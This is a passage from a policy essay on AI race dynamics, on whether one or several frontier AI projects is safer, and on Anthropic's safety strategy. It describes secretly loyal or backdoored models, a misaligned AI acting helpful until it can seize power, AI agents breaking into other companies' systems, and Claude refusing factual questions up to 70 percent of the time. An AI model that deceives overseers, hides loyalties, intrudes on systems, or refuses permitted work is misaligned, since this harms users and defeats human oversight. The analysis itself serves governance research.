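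Better monitoring can backfire at first, because a firm then loses less by waiting until its rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops, so trust and transparency have to improve together.

Shared danger restrains a firm only if the firm can reduce that danger by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains lasting dominance over the loser. A catastrophe would harm both equally, so it doesn't affect a developer's choice between moving first and letting its rival do so, and the developer acts on its fear of losing. This fits the first-mover thesis, in which coming second is nearly as bad as a disaster. The models by Fudenberg and Koh fit companies competing for profit, where a firm that falls behind still has something to protect. Which model applies depends on whether a developer can survive coming second,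 which the two theses dispute.

### An experiment on falling behind

All these results describe what self-interested developers would do if they calculated correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

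In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe always earned the player more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or both players shared them if they were level. The winner might also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

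At the 90 percent level, always choosing Unsafe was a poor strategy. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, a player who did so against someone who always chose Safe would collect about 122 units but keep only 12 on average. Two players who always chose Safe would keep 59 each. People in all the groups still often chose Unsafe.

The researchers had registered their two main hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent behaved almost exactly like those with 60 percent, differing by 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of players' appetite for financial risk did not predict their choices either. The group with a 10 percent maximum, added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about which group took more risks.

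The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran afterwards. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the specification. However, some pairs may contain two bold players. When Fernández Domingos and Han allow each pair to have its own general level of riskiness, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe themselves, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

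Evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.113$). If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being one step further behind instead lowered the estimated odds by about 16 percent. A simpler analysis that ignored these combinations of choices found that players who were ahead tended to take slightly more risks.

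The experiment gives some support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals, but little to the idea that falling behind causes it. Every player had exactly one competitor, so the experiment cannot show what adding another does. Also, only the winner could suffer a setback, so no player had a reason to restrain a rival or to fear a shared catastrophe. An experiment with one, two and three players, in which any player's failure could hurt everyone, would be much more informative about the close-second thesis.

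### What another lab would have to contribute

The case for a second lab rests mainly on things that Gan's model leaves out. Its labs don't learn from one another's safety research, a second lab can't expose or contain the first one's mistakes, and a monopolist never misuses its power, so adding a lab can only add pressure. The labs also start at the same level, so the results show the effect of the number of developers but little about the ideal lead, such as whether a rival should be three weeks or three years behind.

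The omitted benefits might still be too small to matter, and some of Gan's other figures can be used to estimate how large they would have to be. One of these benefits is the exchange of safety findings. Suppose two labs already share theirs and together face the 53 percent risk in the table. A third lab of the same size could increase the shared supply by at most half. In Gan's calculations, raising the rate of safety learning by half lowers the risk for three racing labs from 75 to 59 percent, which is still higher than the 53 percent for two labs without the improvement. Doubling the rate would lower it to 44 percent, but one more lab is unlikely to achieve that unless its researchers are exceptionally good.

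*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models another way to learn from a rival, which is to watch what happens when it releases a system. Two firms each decide whether to release now or to test privately and release later. A release shows whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. Because each firm would like the other to take the risk of releasing first, they sometimes release too little and too late, the opposite of a race to the bottom. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from rushing to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, neither releases anything early, which is also what would maximise their joint profits.

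This model offers some support for having a second developer close behind the leader, since a follower can avoid repeating the leader's mistake. But this helps only if the first failure leaves the follower, and everyone else, able to respond. Similar technology also makes a race to the bottom more likely, because a firm that expects its own system to be safe will expect the same of its rival's, and has more to gain by releasing first. Labs that build similar systems may therefore be more likely to fail together and quicker to release.

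In Gan's baseline, adding a second lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 53 percent, so rivalry would have to prevent almost nine tenths of catastrophes by containing mistakes to make up the difference. A fourth lab raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent in the main version of the model, so it would only have to prevent about 7 percent of catastrophes. Deciding whether to support one more lab is therefore a very different choice when the industry is already racing than when a monopoly could be kept in place.

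The fear of concentrated power may be the best argument for having several competing labs. Suppose that misuse by a monopolist would be as bad as any other catastrophe, and that a second lab would reliably prevent it. In the baseline, two racing labs are better than one only if there is at least about a 50 percent chance that the monopolist would misuse its power. With Gan's lower hazard, the risk is 3.8 percent for one lab and 25 percent for three, so a 22 percent chance of misuse is enough to make three labs preferable. People who know the company and its government well could reasonably put the chance above or below that.

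These thresholds favor monopoly because they assume that a single lab would take almost six years over takeoff when it could finish in 18 months. A real monopolist might move faster because it feared a foreign competitor, needed revenue, or misjudged the danger. If it moved as fast as three racing labs, it would face the same 75 percent risk, and adding a second lab at the same pace would raise that risk only if the second lab brought new dangers.

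## The proposal for a single Western project

In Gan's model, a lab with no rivals is slow and careful, but in practice a government would have to create such a monopoly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quotes this recommendation in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* and considers how to make a project under direct government control less dangerous, but takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

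A government programme could run alongside private companies. Merging them is more radical, and the fullest analysis of that step is the research note that Davidson and Hadshar wrote for Forethought in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. The term does not cover a system in which the government licenses all large training runs but lets several companies carry them out. They use "Western" to mean more or less American, since they count Google DeepMind as American and expect no serious contenders outside the United States and China.

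The most likely legal tool is the Defense Production Act, which the President uses to merge companies in the *AI 2027* scenario. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the government could compel companies to accept defence contracts and then claim so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without support from Congress or the courts.

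Supporters hope that a merger would end the race between American companies and pool enough computing power to stay ahead of China. They also hope it would protect models from theft. A RAND report found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep their models safe from a determined state.

Some add that a merger will happen anyway, because training costs keep rising, the leader will eventually pull away, or the government will take over for national security. Davidson and Hadshar disagree, arguing that a second project can still pay for itself if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and that a government can get closely involved through contracts without owning anything.

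They also think rules could stop the leader from pulling away. One such rule would require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The rule would keep the gap in effective compute to about a factor of ten, however fast takeoff is. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold in a year, its rivals would be at most about a year behind, and if it grew tenfold in a month, at most about a month.

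### The race that a merger would leave

A merger would end the race between American companies but not the race with China. By Gan's baseline figures, merging four American labs while a Chinese one continues would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 81 to 53 percent, but would miss most of the benefit of a true monopoly. Gan assumes that the labs start level, though, and a merged American project would probably start well ahead.

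Davidson and Hadshar expect the domestic benefit of a single project to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other. Regulation could slow several companies down without a merger, so a fair comparison is between one project and several regulated ones. Companies also have reasons to examine their competitors' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

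The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling computing power should increase the American lead, which would leave more room to slow down later. But China might merge its own companies in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead, so much of the benefit of a longer lead would be lost.

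The merged project might also be slow. In the discussion of the note on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, John Wentworth argued that centralising would greatly slow progress. Commenters discussed fusion power as an example. Many groups tried different designs in the 1960s, but then most of the money went to one kind of large reactor, the tokamak, and progress stalled. Another commenter replied that fusion may simply have needed better magnets and electronics, in which case the difficulty caused the centralisation.

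For someone worried about misalignment, slower progress is a reason to merge. Davidson finds this reasonable but does not want the delay to come from bureaucracy, which would also make the project less competent at safety. A better argument, which he and Hadshar accept, is that one project is easier to stop than several because fewer people have to agree.

### How rivals check a monopolist

Davidson and Hadshar object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would be richer than any one company is now, and it would no longer face three restraints that rivals impose.

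A single Western project would leave few outside experts to check its AI for secret loyalties. An AI has a secret loyalty if someone has secretly trained it to favour its developers or a small group. An AI that advises ministers and generals might tilt its advice slightly towards the interests of the person who runs the project, or it might contain a backdoor that makes it obey that person when it receives a certain signal. Finding such a flaw takes people who understand frontier models and have a reason to look. Many of these people now work for competing companies, but after a merger nearly all of them would work for the project they would need to investigate.

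This check is limited because a rival's experts can examine only the models they can access, and the most dangerous secret loyalty would be in a model that the leader keeps for itself. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that competition may also make loyalties easier to plant, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse to skip internal controls. Rivals would be a much better check if the law gave outsiders access to internal models.

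Competitors also push one another to sell good products widely and cheaply. Without them, a project could keep its best AI for itself and leave everybody else far behind. One commenter suggested that competition could instead discourage companies from selling AI. Suppose it costs $10 million to set up a service for selling access to a model. A company would make $100 million if it were the only seller, but if several companies sold equally good models, competition would leave each earning almost nothing from sales, and each would lose its $10 million. They might all prefer that nobody sold access, whereas a monopolist would have a strong reason to sell. The commenter doubted that this would happen in practice, and AI companies do sell their models today. The reply was that a monopolist could sell a weaker model at a high price and use its best one to entrench itself. Its customers would therefore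 probably not have AI good enough to challenge it.

The third restraint is that several companies are separate centres of power. All of them will work with the government, but the President's attention is limited, so a single project would have much closer ties to the White House than each of five companies could. The project would gain the state's resources, and the state would become less independent of it. Davidson and Hadshar fear that a small group could then stage a coup and, if economic growth were explosive enough, hold power permanently.

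Rules could replace some of these restraints. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that such rules are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so whoever controls the project could drop them. A company that keeps its best model to itself while a rival sells an equally good one loses customers whatever the policy is.

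*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating concentration as a catastrophe in itself. It argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts disaster has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why nobody corrects it. Secret loyalties are a good explanation of both. An AI with secret loyalties serves a few people at everyone else's expense, and nobody corrects it because the people who could detect the problem work for the same organisation.

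This argument works only if rivals are close behind the leader. A company two years behind might lack the skill to recognise a subtle flaw in the leader's model, and its own product would put little pressure on the leader to sell. The argument also depends on humans still controlling the AI, because if the first system is misaligned, its loyalty to the head of the project is no longer the main problem.

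### Security and theft

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could expect the best protection the government can offer, but it would also be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would convince the Chinese government that AGI matters above all else and that the United States is trying to dominate. China would then try harder and sooner to steal the model, perhaps before good defences were ready.

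Aaron Scher, a researcher on AI governance, made the case for a single project with some invented numbers. Suppose thieves have a 50 percent chance of stealing the model of a merged project. If there are three companies instead, each might attract less effort, so the chance of success against each falls to 33 percent. The chance of at least one theft is then

$$1 - 0.67^3 \approx 0.70$$

For three companies to be as safe as the merged project, the chance of theft from each would have to fall to about 21 percent. Companies also differ in how much they care about security, and thieves can target the least secure one.

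The calculation assumes that the three defences fail independently. If all three companies relied on the same software and thieves could get into either all of them or none, the chance of any theft would be 33 percent, which is lower than for the merged project. Scher also assumes that the companies have equally good models, but stealing from a company that is a year behind does less damage.

Hadshar replied that several projects only need to be secure enough, not as secure as a single one. She expected the US government could bring two to five projects up to the second-highest level on a common five-level scale of AI security, and perhaps to the highest. A merged project might also employ more people than the separate ones combined, which would mean more people who could leak or spy. For example, the government might replace three companies of 100 employees each with a crash programme of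 1,000. She and Davidson conclude that merging would do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

### A tentative verdict against merging

Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that this is very uncertain. They also say that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Their note relies on judgement, not on a model of how the risks compare.

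They also list what would prove them wrong. The government might be unable to secure several companies, or regulation might fail to slow the race between them. China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. They had seen no convincing plan for checks on a single project that would still work once it became extremely powerful, but someone might design one.

Whether a single project is better also depends on how likely misalignment is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent. One commenter argued that for anyone who expects an AI takeover, the quality of the first project matters far more than the number of projects. Davidson and Hadshar replied that a merger could still increase the risk of takeover by intensifying the race with China.

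In their view, good and bad versions of either arrangement differ more than the two arrangements do. A single project could be an accountable institution or a monopoly run by a few friends of the President. Several companies could be regulated effectively or subjected to rules that waste their time. Either way, much depends on the competence of the US government, and a government that could run one project well could probably also regulate several.

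### Draws from an urn

Scher's main objection was that Davidson and Hadshar had left out the argument that more projects mean more chances to build a misaligned AI. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, with each project adding a draw. If each draw has a 5 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI, the chance of at least one is 23 percent with five draws and 40 percent with ten. Racing adds bad balls to the urn, but the risk rises with every draw even if nobody races.

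The argument also depends on one misaligned AI doing more harm than an aligned one can prevent. Scher thinks attack is easier than defence when the target is humanity, because people die easily and an AI could gain control by threatening a few of them and their families. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to him to favour the attacker. If one developer builds an aligned AI three months before another builds a misaligned one, he doesn't think the lead helps much. He accepts that some defences would work, but most of them, such as controlling who may use advanced chips, amount to centralising AI development.

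A merger reduces the number of draws only if the merged project is patient, since a single project that trained a new model every few months would also draw many times. Scher wants the merged project to inspect each ball carefully, use any aligned AI to improve the contents of the urn, and draw again only when it is confident of the result. A project meant to beat China might not wait that long.

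Davidson answered that Scher was assuming "one bad apple spoils the bunch", when one responsible developer might instead make the others safer. That developer could find an alignment method that works on very capable systems and share it. It could produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to AIs that seek power, which he thinks would make every other developer and regulator more careful. Or it could show that a safe way of working is commercially viable, so that others had no excuse for not adopting it. He thinks these outcomes would be less likely if someone picked one of the top five companies at random and closed the rest.

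Of the three achievements, Scher gave the alignment method a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk, the evidence 30 percent and the example of good practice 20 percent. He doubted whether the alignment method would spread, because companies would have to give valuable secrets to their competitors and he had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products. After Davidson's reply he became somewhat more optimistic about the experimental evidence, though he still expected it to be murky.

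### When a second project helps

Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a 2 in 5 chance of solving it. The single project carries a 60 percent chance that the only powerful AI is misaligned, while the five certainly produce three misaligned AIs and two aligned ones. Five projects are the better bet if the aligned AIs can contain the misaligned ones more than 40 percent of the time.

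If two rivals each have a probability $p$ of building a misaligned AI, and they fail independently, both fail with probability $p^2$. If a careful monopolist fails with probability $q$, and one aligned AI is enough to save the world, two rivals are safer whenever $p^2$ is less than $q$. With $p$ at 0.6 and $q$ at 0.4, the rivals are slightly safer, since $p^2$ is 0.36. In *AI 2027*, however, rivalry pushes $p$ close to 1, so $p^2$ is also close to 1 and having a second developer hardly helps.

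Squaring also requires independence. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the projects always succeed or fail together. The probability that both fail is then

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

In the example, a correlation of only 0.17 raises this to 0.4 and cancels the advantage. Developers use similar methods, so the real correlation could easily be higher.

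One aligned AI may not be enough, however. Suppose a misaligned AI has a probability $a$ of defeating the defences that aligned AIs provide. A second project changes the outcome only when exactly one of the two succeeds. In half of those cases the original project is the good one, and the newcomer causes a disaster with probability $a$. In the other half the original is the bad one, and the newcomer prevents a disaster with probability $1-a$. If rivalry does not change $p$, the second project therefore raises the chance of a good outcome by

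$$p(1-p)(1-\rho)(1-2a)$$

So a second project helps if defence succeeds more than half the time and does harm if it succeeds less than half the time, whatever $p$ is. Correlation makes the benefit or harm smaller but doesn't change which of the two occurs.

The next table gives the chance of a good outcome with more projects. Each project has a 60 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI, independently of the others, and each misaligned AI separately has a chance $a$ of getting past the defences. If every project's AI is misaligned, the outcome is always a disaster.

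| Projects | $a=0$ | $a=0.1$ | $a=0.3$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Two | 64% | 59% | 50% | 40% | 16% |
| Three | 78% | 67% | 48% | 32% | 6% |
| Four | 87% | 70% | 42% | 23% | 3% |
| Six | 95% | 67% | 30% | 12% | 0.4% |

The last column of the table corresponds to Scher's urn, where one bad draw is fatal, and the first corresponds to Davidson's good apple. Between them, the best number of projects depends on how often an attack succeeds. When attacks succeed 10 percent of the time, four projects are best. At 30 percent, two are best, and six are worse than one.

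Davidson also ranks an intermediate number of projects highest. When Scher later asked whether his views had changed, Davidson said he had become more worried about racing but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. He gave no figures. His ranking conflicts with Gan's model, which leaves out the possibility that one lab's AI could contain another's.

The table leaves out racing, which could cancel the benefit. Suppose a monopolist would fail 40 percent of the time and an attack would succeed 30 percent of the time. Two independent rivals are safer only if each one's failure rate stays below 50 percent under competition. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 45 percent. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a close rival can easily raise the leader's failure rate above these limits.

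Nobody has measured $a$ or $\rho$, so the choice between one project and two is a matter of judgement. Scher has since added a reason to expect $a$ to be high. He thinks superintelligent AI could compress a century of technological progress into five years, producing many lethal technologies, and that aligned AIs would have to defend against all of them. If they had a 95 percent chance of defending against each one, their chance of defending against all of them would be 60 percent with ten technologies but less than 50 percent with fourteen, which is low enough for a second project to do harm.

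Davidson partly agrees. He thinks one good project can save the rest now and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. The best number of projects may therefore fall during takeoff. If so, it would make sense to keep several developers while they are still learning to align AI, and to be able to limit the most dangerous training runs later. Davidson would call such limits regulation, while Scher would call them centralisation if a central authority decided who could train what. They disagree less in practice than their terms suggest. The remaining difference is that under regulation, no single organisation owns all the most powerful AI.

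### Safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government project, several of them borrowed from other dangerous industries. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. The colleague designated to carry out the order would have no contact with the model beforehand, so that it could not persuade them to refuse. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

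A civilian board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, would have to approve each major step by a supermajority. These steps include starting a large training run, using the new model inside the project and giving it access to more systems. The staff would have to show that each step was safe, and if they couldn't, the project would stop there. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. Employees who disagreed could take their case anonymously to a review panel through a representative.

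The project would also have one division to prepare for crises, such as a theft or a threat of attack, and another to develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that the government could abandon the race if alignment proved too hard. The board would limit how far AI could speed up the project's own research.

These measures could catch many honest mistakes, and a single project could apply one set of stopping rules without losing ground to a less careful American company. But the measures offer less protection against abuse of power by the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves power concentration out of the proposal's scope, except to suggest that the board judge only technical safety and not how to use the AI. The auditors and reviewers would mostly work for the same government as the people they were checking, so they would protect against secret loyalties less well than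 experts at an independent rival.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest splitting the work instead. A central project would do only the safety tests and the initial, most expensive stage of training. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law would bar the central project from everything else, including selling services and lobbying. This would remove the race to train ever larger models within the West while keeping competition for customers. Every company would also have the same underlying model, so a flaw or secret loyalty in that model could reach all of them, and $\rho$, as used above, would be close to 1.

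### International projects

A project run by several countries could restore some of the independence that a national merger removes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* bases its design on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, a group that includes most of the countries essential to making advanced chips. They would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project permitted them, and would hire one or more companies to build the AI.

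The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles it must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Votes depend on equity, and those eight would together hold 15 percent of it. If all of them sided with the United States, they would bring its share of the vote to 67 percent, just over the threshold.

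Physical controls would back up the votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leadership of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no single government could take the AI and leave. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits if they didn't try to build their own frontier AI or attack the members.

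The design addresses secret loyalties more directly than Hastings-Woodhouse's. The AI's principles would have to prevent loyalty to any one country or person, and each founder would have its own reason to check that they did. To do so, the founders would need experts who could inspect the training process, because splitting up a model's weights does not reveal what someone has trained it to do.

China could still be a rival, although the draft treaty invites it to join as a non-founding member. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson thought the case for merging American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American projects with each other, because no government can regulate a race between the two countries. Hadshar thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree. Another commenter preferred a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a coalition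 that builds several AIs in parallel, each on its own computers. There would then be more than one system, but they would fail independently only if the teams used different methods.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes less sweeping options. One would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that automates AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. In another, the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed an agreed threshold, and invite other countries to draft treaties during the pause.

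Forethought no longer plans to pursue most of this work. In a footnote to the Intelsat proposal, its author reports becoming more hesitant about an international project, because a software-only takeoff now seems likely to be weaker and ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to solve alignment. Both changes also weaken the case for a national merger, since the leader would be less likely to pull away and a government would gain less by replacing the companies.

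## Anthropic: what a careful developer can do without being first

Davidson argued for keeping several projects partly in the hope that one responsible developer might make the others safer. Anthropic's founders had the same hope. They left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, when OpenAI and DeepMind were already well ahead. Anthropic spent its first years as a follower and was among the leaders by 2026, so its history offers some evidence of what a careful developer can do from either position.

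Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the company's strategy a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects rivals to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and to match the practices that attract good staff to it. He adds that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, so it could work even if another company reached transformative AI first.

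### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018, OpenAI took a very different view of what a careful developer should do when it is behind. It promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

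In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, such a promise would remove the harm that a close second does. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, a credible promise from the second team would cut the chance of disaster from 80 percent to zero, as long as no third team was within 0.5 of the leader. But the follower would give up its independence, and with it most of its value as a check on the leader.

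The promise also left OpenAI to judge which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were. If two companies each believed they were the more careful one, both would keep racing without breaking the promise. In the same charter, OpenAI says it has to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough, which is close to Anthropic's reason for competing.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the things that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that reverse the charter's position on competing with other labs, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. By November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power",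 one of the main arguments for the close-second thesis. They may be right. But OpenAI abandoned the promise in the same year that a self-described safety-conscious rival caught up with it, so nobody will learn whether OpenAI would have kept it.

### Karnofsky's case for staying in the race

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest argument for Anthropic's approach, and he has strong personal reasons to favour it. His wife is the company's president, and in an earlier essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he disclosed that she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of his own job is working on Anthropic's safety policy. He tells listeners that he isn't neutral, and most of his claims can be checked against events.

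In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes several ways for a frontier company to reduce risk. It can make safety measures cheap and practical enough that rivals adopt them too. If its reputation for responsibility helps it recruit, rivals have to become more responsible to compete for the same people. It can study its own models and publish what it finds, whatever its rivals do. It can also try out rules that regulators might later impose on everyone.

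All of this takes resources, a burden that people in the field call the safety tax. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic can bear it because many of its best employees joined to do this work, and their talent gives the company some slack. He compares the work with solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on price. A few years earlier, he had doubted that any company could both compete at the frontier and put safety first. In 2025 he thought Anthropic was managing both, but warned that this might not last.

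He hopes that several companies' AIs could counter a rogue one, because he thinks the side with 90 percent of the resources usually wins. But he says people would be in serious trouble if almost all the AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

So this benefit depends on safety methods spreading. A careful company that keeps its methods to itself does little for this kind of safety, even if its own systems are excellent. Suppose five equally strong developers each have an independent 60 percent chance of building an aligned AI, and the world is safe if at least four succeed. The chance of a safe world is then 34 percent. It rises to 44 percent if Anthropic alone raises its own chance to 90 percent, and to 92 percent if all five do.

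### Which measures have spread

Karnofsky's clearest example of a measure that spread is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Every major developer uses it. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published the method in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. The example shows that methods spread between developers, but it isn't evidence about whether another company was needed to invent them.

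It is also debatable whether the method counts as safety work. Karnofsky mentions the criticism that it is really a commercial innovation, which succeeded because it makes AI more useful. A similar problem applies to any safety measure that rivals might copy. They adopt a measure most readily when it is profitable, but then they had a reason to develop it without Anthropic. Anthropic deserves the most credit when it develops an expensive measure that rivals can then copy cheaply.

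The Constitutional Classifiers may be such a case. They are separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and they make it much harder to trick Claude into helping with, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic put a lot of effort into getting them to work and more into making them affordable. In 2025 Karnofsky said other companies could easily adopt them, but that doesn't show that any had. OpenAI released a model with its own screening for biological risks that July, two months after Anthropic introduced its strongest protections. That gap is too short to suggest copying, and both companies had been preparing for the same danger.

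Some useful measures add a lot of computing overhead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI introduced new monitoring that adds about 20 percent. OpenAI probably didn't need a competitor's example to accept such a large overhead, because it had had an embarrassing accident of its own.

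In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were on the whole at least as well aligned as its own. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70 percent of the time in one test, while its own models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

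The close-second thesis predicts this kind of mutual checking, although the checking here covered only models that were already on sale. The results also suggest that the company with the most careful reputation doesn't always have the best-behaved models.

### Recruits and customers

Amodei's evidence for the recruiting channel comes from thousands of job candidates. Many joined, he writes, because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

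The mechanism is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and their employers want to know why they leave. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and employers may become interested in a practice without adopting it.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, are a possible example from 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme, with four outside groups, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The timing fits Amodei's account. However, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry in the meantime, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government, or to its own accidents over the summer.

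Whether customers reward safety is more doubtful, and Amodei claims only that they sometimes do. One of his own examples suggests the opposite. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and competitors use that strictness to win customers.

Both sides of this dispute can be right because "aligned" covers different things. Commercial pressure helps with failures that customers can see, while the first-mover thesis is mostly about failures that they can't. A business will pay for a coding agent that follows instructions and doesn't fake its results, since it suffers directly when the agent does otherwise. It gains nothing from a filter that stops strangers from building weapons, and sometimes the filter blocks the business's own work. It also can't punish a supplier for a misaligned model that behaves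 perfectly until it has a chance to seize power. Karnofsky points out that an AI with such aims would do best to be as helpful and honest as possible while people put it in charge of more and more.

### Evidence about risk

There is stronger evidence that a frontier company can inform the world about danger. In 2026 Anthropic began to publish regular reports on the risks from its models, and it gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a private version of one report along with extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

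Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its conclusions depended on the removed information. The published findings were still awkward for the company. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

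Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met a related threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says Anthropic based this determination on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. The review may have influenced the decision, but the order of events alone can't show that it did.

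An academic laboratory could not have produced this evidence, because measuring how much AI accelerates a frontier company's research requires access to such a company. But METR could have done the same work at OpenAI. The evidence therefore requires a developer near the front that is willing to give outside researchers access, and being first only makes the warning come earlier.

### How safety frameworks spread

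A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities. For instance, if a model can help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company will make sure that users can't easily get around its restrictions. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own.

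Anthropic says its policy pushed OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). This is probably at least half true, but the non-profit METR shares the credit. Karnofsky recalls that he developed the idea with METR and Paul Christiano in 2023, when AI companies wanted to look responsible, and then tried to persuade the companies to adopt it. One company still had to go first, and it helped that Anthropic was a competitor of the others. Karnofsky argues in the *Playbook* that companies copy what already works elsewhere far more readily than they experiment.

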